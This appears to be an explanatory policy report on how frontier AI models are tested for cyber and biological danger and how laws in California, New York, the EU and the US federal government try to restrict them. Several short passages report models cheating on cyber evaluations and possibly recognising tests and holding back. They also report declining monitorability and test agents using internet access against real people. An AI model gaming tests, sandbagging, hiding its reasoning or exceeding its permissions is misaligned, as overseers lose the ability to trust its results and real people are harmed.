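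A success shows that the model can do the task under the test conditions. A failure is harder to interpret, because the testers may have prompted the model badly or stopped too soon. If a model succeeds in 30 percent of attempts, testers who try three times will see only failures about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34). Evaluations therefore establish a minimum for a model's ability, not a maximum.

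High scores can mislead as well. OpenAI found that its model Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, and it used two flaws that nobody had reported. That settled the doubt fairly well, but OpenAI had to build a second test to do it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations.

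### The British cyber ranges

AISI's best-known tests in 2026 used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. The first, The Last Ones, simulates a small company's network. It has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to do so. On average, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit.

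In December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Zero Energy had stronger defences than The Last Ones, which had weak spots put there for a model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the newer range had no deliberately planted way in.

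| Reported | Range | Model | Attempts that solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April | Cooling Tower (industrial systems) | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
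| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The May figures come from an AISI post quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI saw both models form and test hypotheses and build their own tools, behavior it had not seen in its earlier ranges.

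The conditions helped the models in several ways. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do with the public version. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network had automated security controls but no security team watching it, and that a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold. However, they had no internet access, and the network was smaller than most companies' networks, which gave them less to navigate but also fewer ways in. Alert defenders on a live network might have stopped them. Zero Energy can't show whether they would have, but it does show that the models can find their own way through a well-built network.

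A model's failure on a test can be weak evidence that it lacks the ability being tested. When Mythos Preview failed the Cooling Tower range in April, AISI warned that this didn't necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck on the ordinary office-computing parts. A newer version solved the range a month later. A regulator would have had very weak grounds for certifying the April model as unable to attack industrial systems.

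A test written into law could also go out of date within months, since it no longer helps a regulator tell leading models apart once they all pass it. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to last much longer, but two models solved it the first time AISI used it. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model can complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

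Whether a model counts as too dangerous also depends on who tests it. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, reports that the model succeeded on 63 percent of easy challenges, 30 percent of medium ones and 39 percent of hard ones, and solved none in the top "Elite" category. A ban on models that can solve Zero Energy would therefore cover GPT-6 Astra, but a ban based on Irregular's Elite challenges would not. (The model also did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are not a reliable guide to difficulty.) The European Commission told companies in 2025 that outside evaluators' methods might at first be inconsistent and that it would take this into account in enforcement, but a criminal court would have less room to do so.

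Testing a dangerous model can itself cause harm. In August, AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had used their internet access to act against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and tightened its security. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) announced at the start of October that most testing could resume. If a law required a government test before every release, a pause like that would delay every developer waiting for a test.

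### A test of biological knowledge

Testers can't responsibly ask a model to help make a dangerous virus and wait to see whether it works, so many biological evaluations measure knowledge instead. In April 2025, Götting and colleagues published the *Virology Capabilities Test*, a set of 322 questions about laboratory problems, such as why an experiment has failed. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, the best model in the study, scored 43.8 percent and outperformed 94 percent of the experts.

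Troubleshooting is worth testing because much of it is practical know-how that textbooks leave out, and amateurs struggle partly because they lack it. Someone following a model's advice would still need materials, equipment and some manual skill. The result is a strong reason to investigate further, but it would justify a ban only if the law forbade models that know more than virologists. Most people who want a ban are worried about a novice using a model to produce a pathogen.

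All these evaluations also assume that the model is performing as well as it can. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and could then behave differently or hold back. Testers can look for signs of this in a model's written reasoning, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties oversight depends on are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. This doesn't mean that models are failing capability tests on purpose, but it does make a failed attempt weaker evidence that an ability is missing.

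### What a test result is worth to each side

Suppose 5 out of 100 models are dangerous, and a test catches 80 percent of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 10 percent of the safe ones. The test finds 4 dangerous models, misses 1, and flags 9 or 10 of the 95 safe models. A flagged model has only about a 30 percent chance of being dangerous. A model that passes has about a 1.2 percent chance of being dangerous, down from 5 percent before the test.

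If the government has to prove that a model is dangerous, a flag is not enough. It falls far short of the criminal standard of proof, and it also fails the ordinary civil standard, which requires showing that the model is more likely dangerous than not. With no other evidence, all five dangerous models would stay legal.

If the developer has to prove safety, the outcome depends on the standard of proof. A law that accepts a passing test result would stop four dangerous models, let one through and block nine or ten safe ones. A law that requires the chance of danger to be below 1 percent would block all 100 models, because even those that pass the test have at least a 1 percent chance of being dangerous.

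A second test with the same error rates would help both sides, as long as its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. About three dangerous models and one safe one would fail both tests, so a model that failed both would have a 77 percent chance of being dangerous, which might be enough to win a civil case but not a criminal one. A model that passed both would have about a 0.3 percent chance of being dangerous. That is low enough for the strict law, although some 18 safe models would fail at least one test and stay banned. But the mistakes would probably be related, because if the first testers missed an ability that only a better prompt would reveal, the second testers may well miss it too.

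The calculation also depends on how many models are dangerous, which nobody knows. If 50 in 100 were, the same test would flag 40 dangerous models and 5 safe ones, and a flagged model would have an 89 percent chance of being dangerous. Two people who disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is can therefore reasonably draw opposite conclusions about a ban from the same test result. This is also a good argument for using compute as a filter. If a regulator tests only the largest models, a larger share of them are probably dangerous, so each flag is more likely to be correct.

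### Can anyone prove that an ability is absent?

In industries such as nuclear power, operators often have to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. AISI began working on safety cases for AI in 2024. A safety case can draw on many tests and has to explain why they are enough, so a regulator can challenge each step of the argument separately.

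One kind of safety case argues that a model is unable to do a particular harm. AISI published a template for this in November 2024, using cyberattacks as the example. The developer lists the ways the model could cause harm, chooses tasks that each of them would require, and shows that the model fails those tasks even when skilled testers try hard to make it succeed. The argument works best when the model fails by a wide margin. According to AISI, the best models in spring 2024 could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. A developer could then have argued quite convincingly that its model couldn't take over a company network by itself, but nobody could honestly argue that about GPT-6.2 Astra after Zero Energy.

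The hardest cases are the ones in between. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not "rule out" that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in the company's own safety framework. A model can reach that level by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI had the weights, the training records and as much time with the model as it wanted, and it still couldn't show that the ability was absent. That admission would have been enough to stop Astra under a law like the one Harris wanted, but it would have proved nothing if the government had the burden of proof.

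OpenAI later rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, and AISI's results supported the rating. The company released the model anyway, with tighter safeguards on cybersecurity help and, as Thesis9 reports, extra vetting for customers who wanted broader access. This relies on a different safety argument, which accepts that the model has the ability but claims that customers won't be able to use it for harm. In 2025, AISI published an example of a safety case built on safeguards. Such a case might persuade a regulator, but it wouldn't satisfy a ban on any model that has the ability, and it covers the model only while the developer controls access.

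Harris's version would have been even harder to satisfy, because he wanted the proof before development, when there is no model to test. A developer could train smaller models by the same method and extrapolate from them. Extrapolation works fairly well for a model's average prediction error, but it is much less reliable for a particular ability, such as breaking into networks. Lawmakers could instead let developers train in stages, test the unfinished model at each stage, and continue only while it remained well short of the forbidden level. The regulator would then have a model to examine, but the developer would already be partway to building the one the law was meant to prevent. The law would also have to state how small a chance of danger is small enough, because otherwise a cautious regulator could always ask for another test.

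## Has any law or government stopped a frontier model?

No government has publicly used a law written for frontier AI to take a model off the market, but the United States used export controls to take two models off the market for 19 days in June 2026. A law against dangerous models has to state how much danger is too much. California's legislature chose "unreasonable risk" as the standard in 2024, but the governor vetoed the bill. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025 and removed it nine months later.

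### The clause in SB 1047

One sentence of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have barred developers from releasing a covered model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". A covered model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. A fine-tuned version of such a model counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have revised the operation thresholds every year, while the dollar thresholds would have risen only with inflation.

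The bill defined critical harm to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity counted, but the bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

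The ban also covered use inside the company. A developer could train and test a risky model, but could not use it for anything else. Suppose Heron, the imaginary model from the comparison of definitions above, had used 2 × 10^26 operations and cost $150 million to train. Its developer would have had to assess it before letting staff use it for ordinary work.

American courts usually decide what is "unreasonable" by weighing how likely and how serious a harm is against the burden of preventing it. That makes the clause much milder than the ban Harris proposed in Canada. It depended on the risk that remained after safeguards, so a developer could release a model with dangerous abilities if it controlled access well enough. The developer also did not have to convince a regulator first. It would assess the model, keep records of its tests and make its own decision. If the state's attorney general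 disagreed, he could sue to stop the release, but he would have to prove his case.

The June 2024 version of the bill was stricter. It would have required "reasonable assurance" that a developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk and, from 2028, a certificate from an accredited auditor before release. By August, the standard was "reasonable care", which concerns how a developer behaves rather than what it can guarantee, and an annual audit had replaced the certificate. The state could fine a developer up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones, but only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

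*SB 1047* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the June version of the bill, defended it as "not onerous". The bill covered only models that cost over $100 million to train, and its risk assessments resembled what leading developers already claimed to do. Three advocacy groups sponsored it, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade associations opposed it.

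### Why Newsom vetoed it

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to choosing which models to regulate by their cost and compute. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

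One of those objections implies that the law should cover more models, and the other that it should cover fewer. Newsom seems to have wanted a law based on actual risk, which could address both objections. But without first filtering models by compute, somebody would have to test a great many of them.

His description of the bill was also incomplete. The bill used compute to decide which developers had to assess their models, but it restricted release based on the risk of critical harm, so a large model that did nothing dangerous would have been legal. His complaint is stronger against the paperwork, because even harmless covered models needed a safety protocol, an annual audit and a yearly statement signed by a senior officer.

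Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that an evidence-based state law might be warranted if Congress did nothing. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's main author, replied that the veto left companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", according to Legal Dive.

### SB 53, a law about disclosure

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, which reported in June 2025. Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, to carry out the group's recommendations, and Newsom signed it that September. It became the first US state law on frontier developers, but it does not ban the release of models.

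SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material chance that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. When they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must describe how they secure unreleased weights and, about every three months, send the state's emergency services office a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally. These last two duties cover models still inside the lab, which Canada's AIDA would not have covered.

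A large developer must also comply with its own framework, which gives the law more force than a simple disclosure rule. If a framework commits the company not to release a model above some level of danger, releasing one would break the law. The promises to halt or pause that Sanders' office quoted would therefore matter in California if they appeared in a company's current framework. But no company has to make such a promise, and a company that has made one can withdraw it if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

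Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the OpenAI agents that got onto the internet on their own in 2026 would not have qualified unless they had hurt someone. OpenAI might still have had to report the incident under a separate category, for models that deceive their developer to escape its controls and materially increase catastrophic risk.

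SB 53 lost a good deal on its way through the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists changes made to answer the bill's opponents. Lawmakers dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and took away the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed it. (The committee noted that some groups might not have had time to reconsider after the last amendments.)

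### New York passes a ban and removes it

New York's RAISE Act started out closer to SB 1047. Under the version the legislature passed in June 2025, a large developer could not deploy a frontier model when its deployment carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Critical harm included the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. The bill also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute to make them cost more than $5 million. A compute threshold alone could miss these models.

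Industry groups pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to reject or change the bill. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reports that the AI Alliance argued that developers cannot foresee every harm their products might cause, and that companies would respond to the bill by not offering advanced models in New York. The first point is not very strong against the deployment ban, because a court would seldom call a risk unreasonable if nobody could have foreseen it. The threat to leave New York is harder to assess, because a company that withdrew would lose a large market but might not want a jury to decide, after a disaster, which risks had been reasonable.

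Hochul signed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it to resemble California's law. There is a good case for matching rules, because developers sell the same models in both states, and two sets of reports on the same risks would cost more without making anyone much safer. But California had no ban on deployment, so New York had to drop its own to match. The version Hochul signed in March 2026 removed both the ban and the audit requirement.

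President Trump may have added to the pressure by issuing an executive order aimed at state AI laws eight days before Hochul first signed. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the leaked draft of that order "aggressive and controversial" and found the signed version virtually identical in substance. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but it can direct federal lawyers to challenge one in court. If New York's law closely followed California's, the state would at least not be the obvious first target.

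| Version | Ban on risky releases | Outside audit | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Yes | Annual | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
| SB 53, signed 2025 | No | No | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, passed June 2025 | Yes | Yes | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act, signed March 2026 | No | No | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's original fines of $10 million and $30 million match what SB 1047 would have imposed for the cheapest model it covered, at 10 and 30 percent of $100 million in compute. For a model that cost $1 billion in compute, SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of $100 million. The $1 million maximum now in force is a thousandth of that model's compute cost, so it is unlikely to deter a developer that expects a release to bring in billions. The developer may worry more about bad publicity or a lawsuit that relies on its own published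 framework.

New York's amended law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules to implement it, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. In this respect New York goes further than California, whose emergency services office mostly collects reports.

### Europe bans uses, not capabilities

The European Union's AI Act does contain outright bans, in Article 5, and they have applied since February 2025. They cover practices such as:

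- manipulating people, or exploiting their age, disability or poverty, in ways that cause significant harm
- scoring people on their social behaviour so that they suffer unjustified treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of them
- building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately
- inferring employees' or pupils' emotions, with medical and safety exceptions

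None of the bans in Article 5 depends on how capable a system is, so even a simple program could break them. Article 5 would not prohibit a company from selling a model that could take over a hospital's network.

Elsewhere, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has capabilities that could create systemic risk, though the developer can argue otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer that fulfils these duties may sell the model.

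But if they prove inadequate, the Commission can ask a developer under Article 93 to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2026, and it can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 is the closest European law comes to a power to stop a frontier model because it is dangerous. The Commission would use it against one model at a time, on evidence about that model, whereas a capability ban would apply to every developer from the start.

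Lawmakers can also add to Article 5. A ban on "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 and that took effect the following July. So the EU can amend Article 5 within about eight months when the harm is obvious and few people defend the product. To ban extreme capabilities, lawmakers would have to agree on a definition and a test as well as on the harm.

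In the spring of 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI under data protection law to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. The authority was concerned about privacy and children's access. OpenAI resolved these concerns mostly by adding notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

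### The June 2026 order

The American federal government took up frontier AI because of cybersecurity concerns. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that the technology industry and others in the White House objected. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that in late May the White House abruptly postponed an executive order after inviting AI executives to the signing.

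Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before wider release. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the final order allowed 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has agencies develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners. The test measures only cyber abilities, so a model that was excellent at designing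 pathogens but poor at hacking would not be covered.

Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. In CEI's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, Wayne Crews praised the order for rejecting licensing but worried about the government's growing role in identifying frontier models and selecting partners. An article in Just Security argued that the order built the "scaffolding" a mandatory system would need, most importantly a government test for when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

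### Nineteen days without Fable

Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter applying export controls to its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models until 1 July.

The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the action a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable, while others wrote that the government had removed the public's access. Both descriptions can be true. American export rules can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. Anthropic presumably could not sort its users by nationality quickly, so the safe way to comply was to block everyone. If so, a rule meant to keep technology from foreigners also cut off Americans' access.

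Next, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners and said publicly that it had limited the release at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In October, Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) asked which models the framework covered, who had seen it and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

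### Is this licensing without a statute?

Conner, a vice president at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, had already argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together gave the president control over when companies may release powerful models. No single step created a licence, he argued, and the president had no explicit authority from Congress for this control. On this view, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, which is usually friendlier to the administration, reached the same conclusion in June. Its author had predicted that the order would produce an involuntary approval system and thought events had proved him right.

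The administration's best defence is the text of its order, which makes cooperation voluntary and disclaims licensing. Conner calls the export controls "a stark contradiction" of that text, but legally they may not be, because Section 3(c) limits only what that section of the order authorises, and the Commerce Department's power over exports comes from an Act of Congress. The action against Anthropic therefore had some statutory basis, even if Congress never meant the Act to cover a chatbot with domestic users. No statute supports the expectation that a company will wait for approval before a public launch.

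In practice, OpenAI waited about 12 days, and a company that delays a launch until officials approve it is in much the same position as one that needs a licence. This is good evidence for Conner's description of the summer of 2026. The evidence for a lasting system is weaker, because it comes from two companies in a single month and the framework that followed may have changed the practice. Outsiders cannot check whether it did, which is a fair complaint about the arrangement.

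Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. He worries more about what a president could do with an unwritten power. Officials could name one political party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave the other out, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, so outsiders could not easily tell whether a decision was based on security or a grudge. Published criteria, written reasons and a right to go to court would make this easier to judge. They would also help an honest government, which could point to the record when a company accused it of favouritism.

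### A statutory power to suspend models

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed the *FRONTIER Act* in the House of Representatives in July 2026. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill uses the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations, and its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows SB 53's.

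The procedure has two stages. After a preliminary finding, the secretary can issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, normally once the developer has had a chance to respond and fix the problem. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the department then has 30 days to hold it and decide. To continue the suspension, the secretary must issue a final order with written reasons. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. A developer that violates an order faces a fine of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully faces up to 10 years in prison.

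Suppose the secretary suspends a model on 1 March. If the developer takes all 10 days allowed to request a hearing, a decision might not come until 10 April. A final order on 15 April would keep the model off the market until the middle of July. The developer could ask a court to review the decision only after that order, unless it claimed the law itself was unconstitutional. The court could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but it would not decide for itself whether the model was dangerous.

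The June withdrawal would have fitted easily within the first stage of the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic could have had a hearing at the Commerce Department, and Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days, but no court would have judged whether the evidence was good enough. That is a gap in a bill meant to control executive power. The bill's supporters could reply that a dangerous model can do a lot of damage in 45 days, and that a court would defeat the order's purpose by freezing it during a lawsuit.

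The word "imminent" also restrains the secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending", so the catastrophe itself does not have to be imminent. A secretary who wanted to suspend GPT-6.2 Astra could cite OpenAI's Critical rating and argue that the risk was already present. OpenAI would answer that its safeguards made the risk too small to be material, and the department would decide who was right. At the hearing, the department would have to show only that "adequate evidence" supported the order. That standard is far easier to meet than the criminal standard in the Sanders and Casar bill, and it suits a temporary measure better than a permanent one.

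In return, the bill would bar any official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. The rule would apply whenever catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the reason, so a judge could enforce it even if the government gave another reason, such as keeping technology from a rival country.

The bill would also revive the audits that California and New York dropped. Large developers would need an annual audit of whether they had followed their own frameworks. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a federally licensed assessor to judge whether those frameworks were good enough. The assessor would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A bad assessment would not by itself block a release,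 but an assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary, who could then issue an order.

### The Senate draft and the state laws

Three senators have been negotiating a bill of their own. John Thune is the majority leader, Ted Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee and Amy Klobuchar is the senior Democrat in the talks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a Reuters report on their draft. Developers would have a duty of care, meaning that they must design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. In mid-September the senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the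 safety tests. (Other federal proposals from 2026 include the AI Kill Switch Act and, in September, the American AI Security Act.)

A duty of care would bring back part of SB 1047, which also required developers to take reasonable care. A power to block releases would go further than SB 1047, under which California would have had to persuade a judge to stop a release. Under the draft, as Reuters described it, the government could block a release without going to court first, and the company would have to sue to challenge the decision.

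The Senate draft and the FRONTIER Act would both override state laws, which lawyers call preemption. Supporters argue that a developer selling one model across the country should follow one set of rules. Critics fear that Congress would cancel the only existing frontier AI laws and replace them with something weaker. That fear is not well founded for the FRONTIER Act, which would require more of the largest developers than SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act does. It may be justified for the Senate draft, but nobody can tell without the text.

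The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers regarding catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. These areas cover most of SB 53 and RAISE. Developers would probably argue about the word "new", since the bill bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, and pass general laws that don't single out AI developers.

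Read literally, the bill might displace California's existing mild law but leave the state free to enact the ban that Newsom vetoed, because a plain ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk is not disclosure, auditing or reporting. Obernolte probably did not intend that, and a court might still find that a state ban conflicted with the federal system.

None of these federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act faces the same early January deadline as S. 2938 and the Sanders and Casar bill. Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. In September, he said the committee might hold one after all.

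## How much danger does open release add?

The Commerce Department could take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 because Anthropic held the weights and could cut off access. On 4 November 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model did about as well as Mythos 5 at attacking three new simulated networks. No government can withdraw Kimi K3.1 Pro, because nobody knows who has a copy.

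Attackers already have search engines, older open models and closed models that they can sometimes trick, so a new open release accounts for only part of the danger they pose. Anyone deciding whether to restrict publication needs some idea of how large that part is.

### What publication changes

Once the weights are public, the developer can't control the copies, even if hosting sites agree to take the model down. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) adds that restrictions on who may download a model are hard to enforce, and gives the example of Meta's first LLaMA model, which the company meant only for approved users.

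The developer can't watch for misuse either. Companies that host open models for customers could, but a criminal can avoid them by running the model on private machines.

Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards almost entirely. OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned their own open-weight model until it almost never refused unsafe requests, with no loss of general ability. Some models have few safeguards to remove. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, helped with offensive hacking without objecting when AISI and its American counterpart tested it.

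### What openness gives

Scientists need the weights to study how a model works inside. They also need the model to stay available, because they can't repeat an experiment on a closed model after its developer retires it. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. Businesses can adapt the model to their own data, and several hosts can compete to run it, which lowers the price. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open model three points behind the best closed one on a general index, at 60 percent of the price. Mozilla campaigns for openness, but the figures come from a public index and published price lists. Kapoor and colleagues are more cautious about competition, since open models do little to reduce a few companies' control over chips and computing.

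Users can also overrule a developer's choices about what a model should say. Perplexity, a search company, retrained the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions that the Chinese government censors. Technically this is much like removing a safeguard, but most people outside China would call it an improvement.

Mozilla's most appealing examples are a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava on a phone with no signal. These are good arguments against restricting open models in general, but weaker ones against restricting frontier models, because a model that fits on a phone would fall far below any threshold in the bills described so far. The hospital might lose more, though it could often manage with a slightly older model.

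Open release can also help security. Moonshot argues that open-weight models let more organisations inspect and repair their own software, including neglected old systems. A closed developer may block this work by mistake, since a request to find a security hole looks the same whether it comes from the software's owner or an attacker. But an attacker needs only one hole, and finding holes does not help defenders who don't fix them.

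### What counts as added danger

The marginal risk of a release is the danger it adds beyond what would have existed without it. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues developed a method for assessing this risk for open models. The analyst first describes a particular threat, including the attackers and their resources, then works out how much of that harm already happens and which defences already limit it. The analyst then asks what open models add, how easily defenders could respond, and which assumptions the answer depends on.

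Suppose a criminal gang's attacks succeed 5 times in 100 with a search engine, 8 with an older open model, 9 with a closed model it has learned to trick, and 12 with a newly published open model. The new model adds 7 successes compared with the search engine, but only 3 compared with the closed model, which the gang would otherwise have used. If software companies then use the new model to fix their products and the gang's successes fall to 10, the new model adds only 1 compared with the closed model. Supporters and critics of open release can therefore agree on all these numbers but give different estimates of the added danger, because they use different comparisons or disagree about whether to count the fixes.

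Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. Those six might still have been right about the danger, but they had not shown that open models increased it. The team also assessed two cases itself. It found considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, because open image models made them much easier to produce and several known incidents had already hurt people. It judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools for this and the team knew of no evidence that anyone had used an open model successfully for it.

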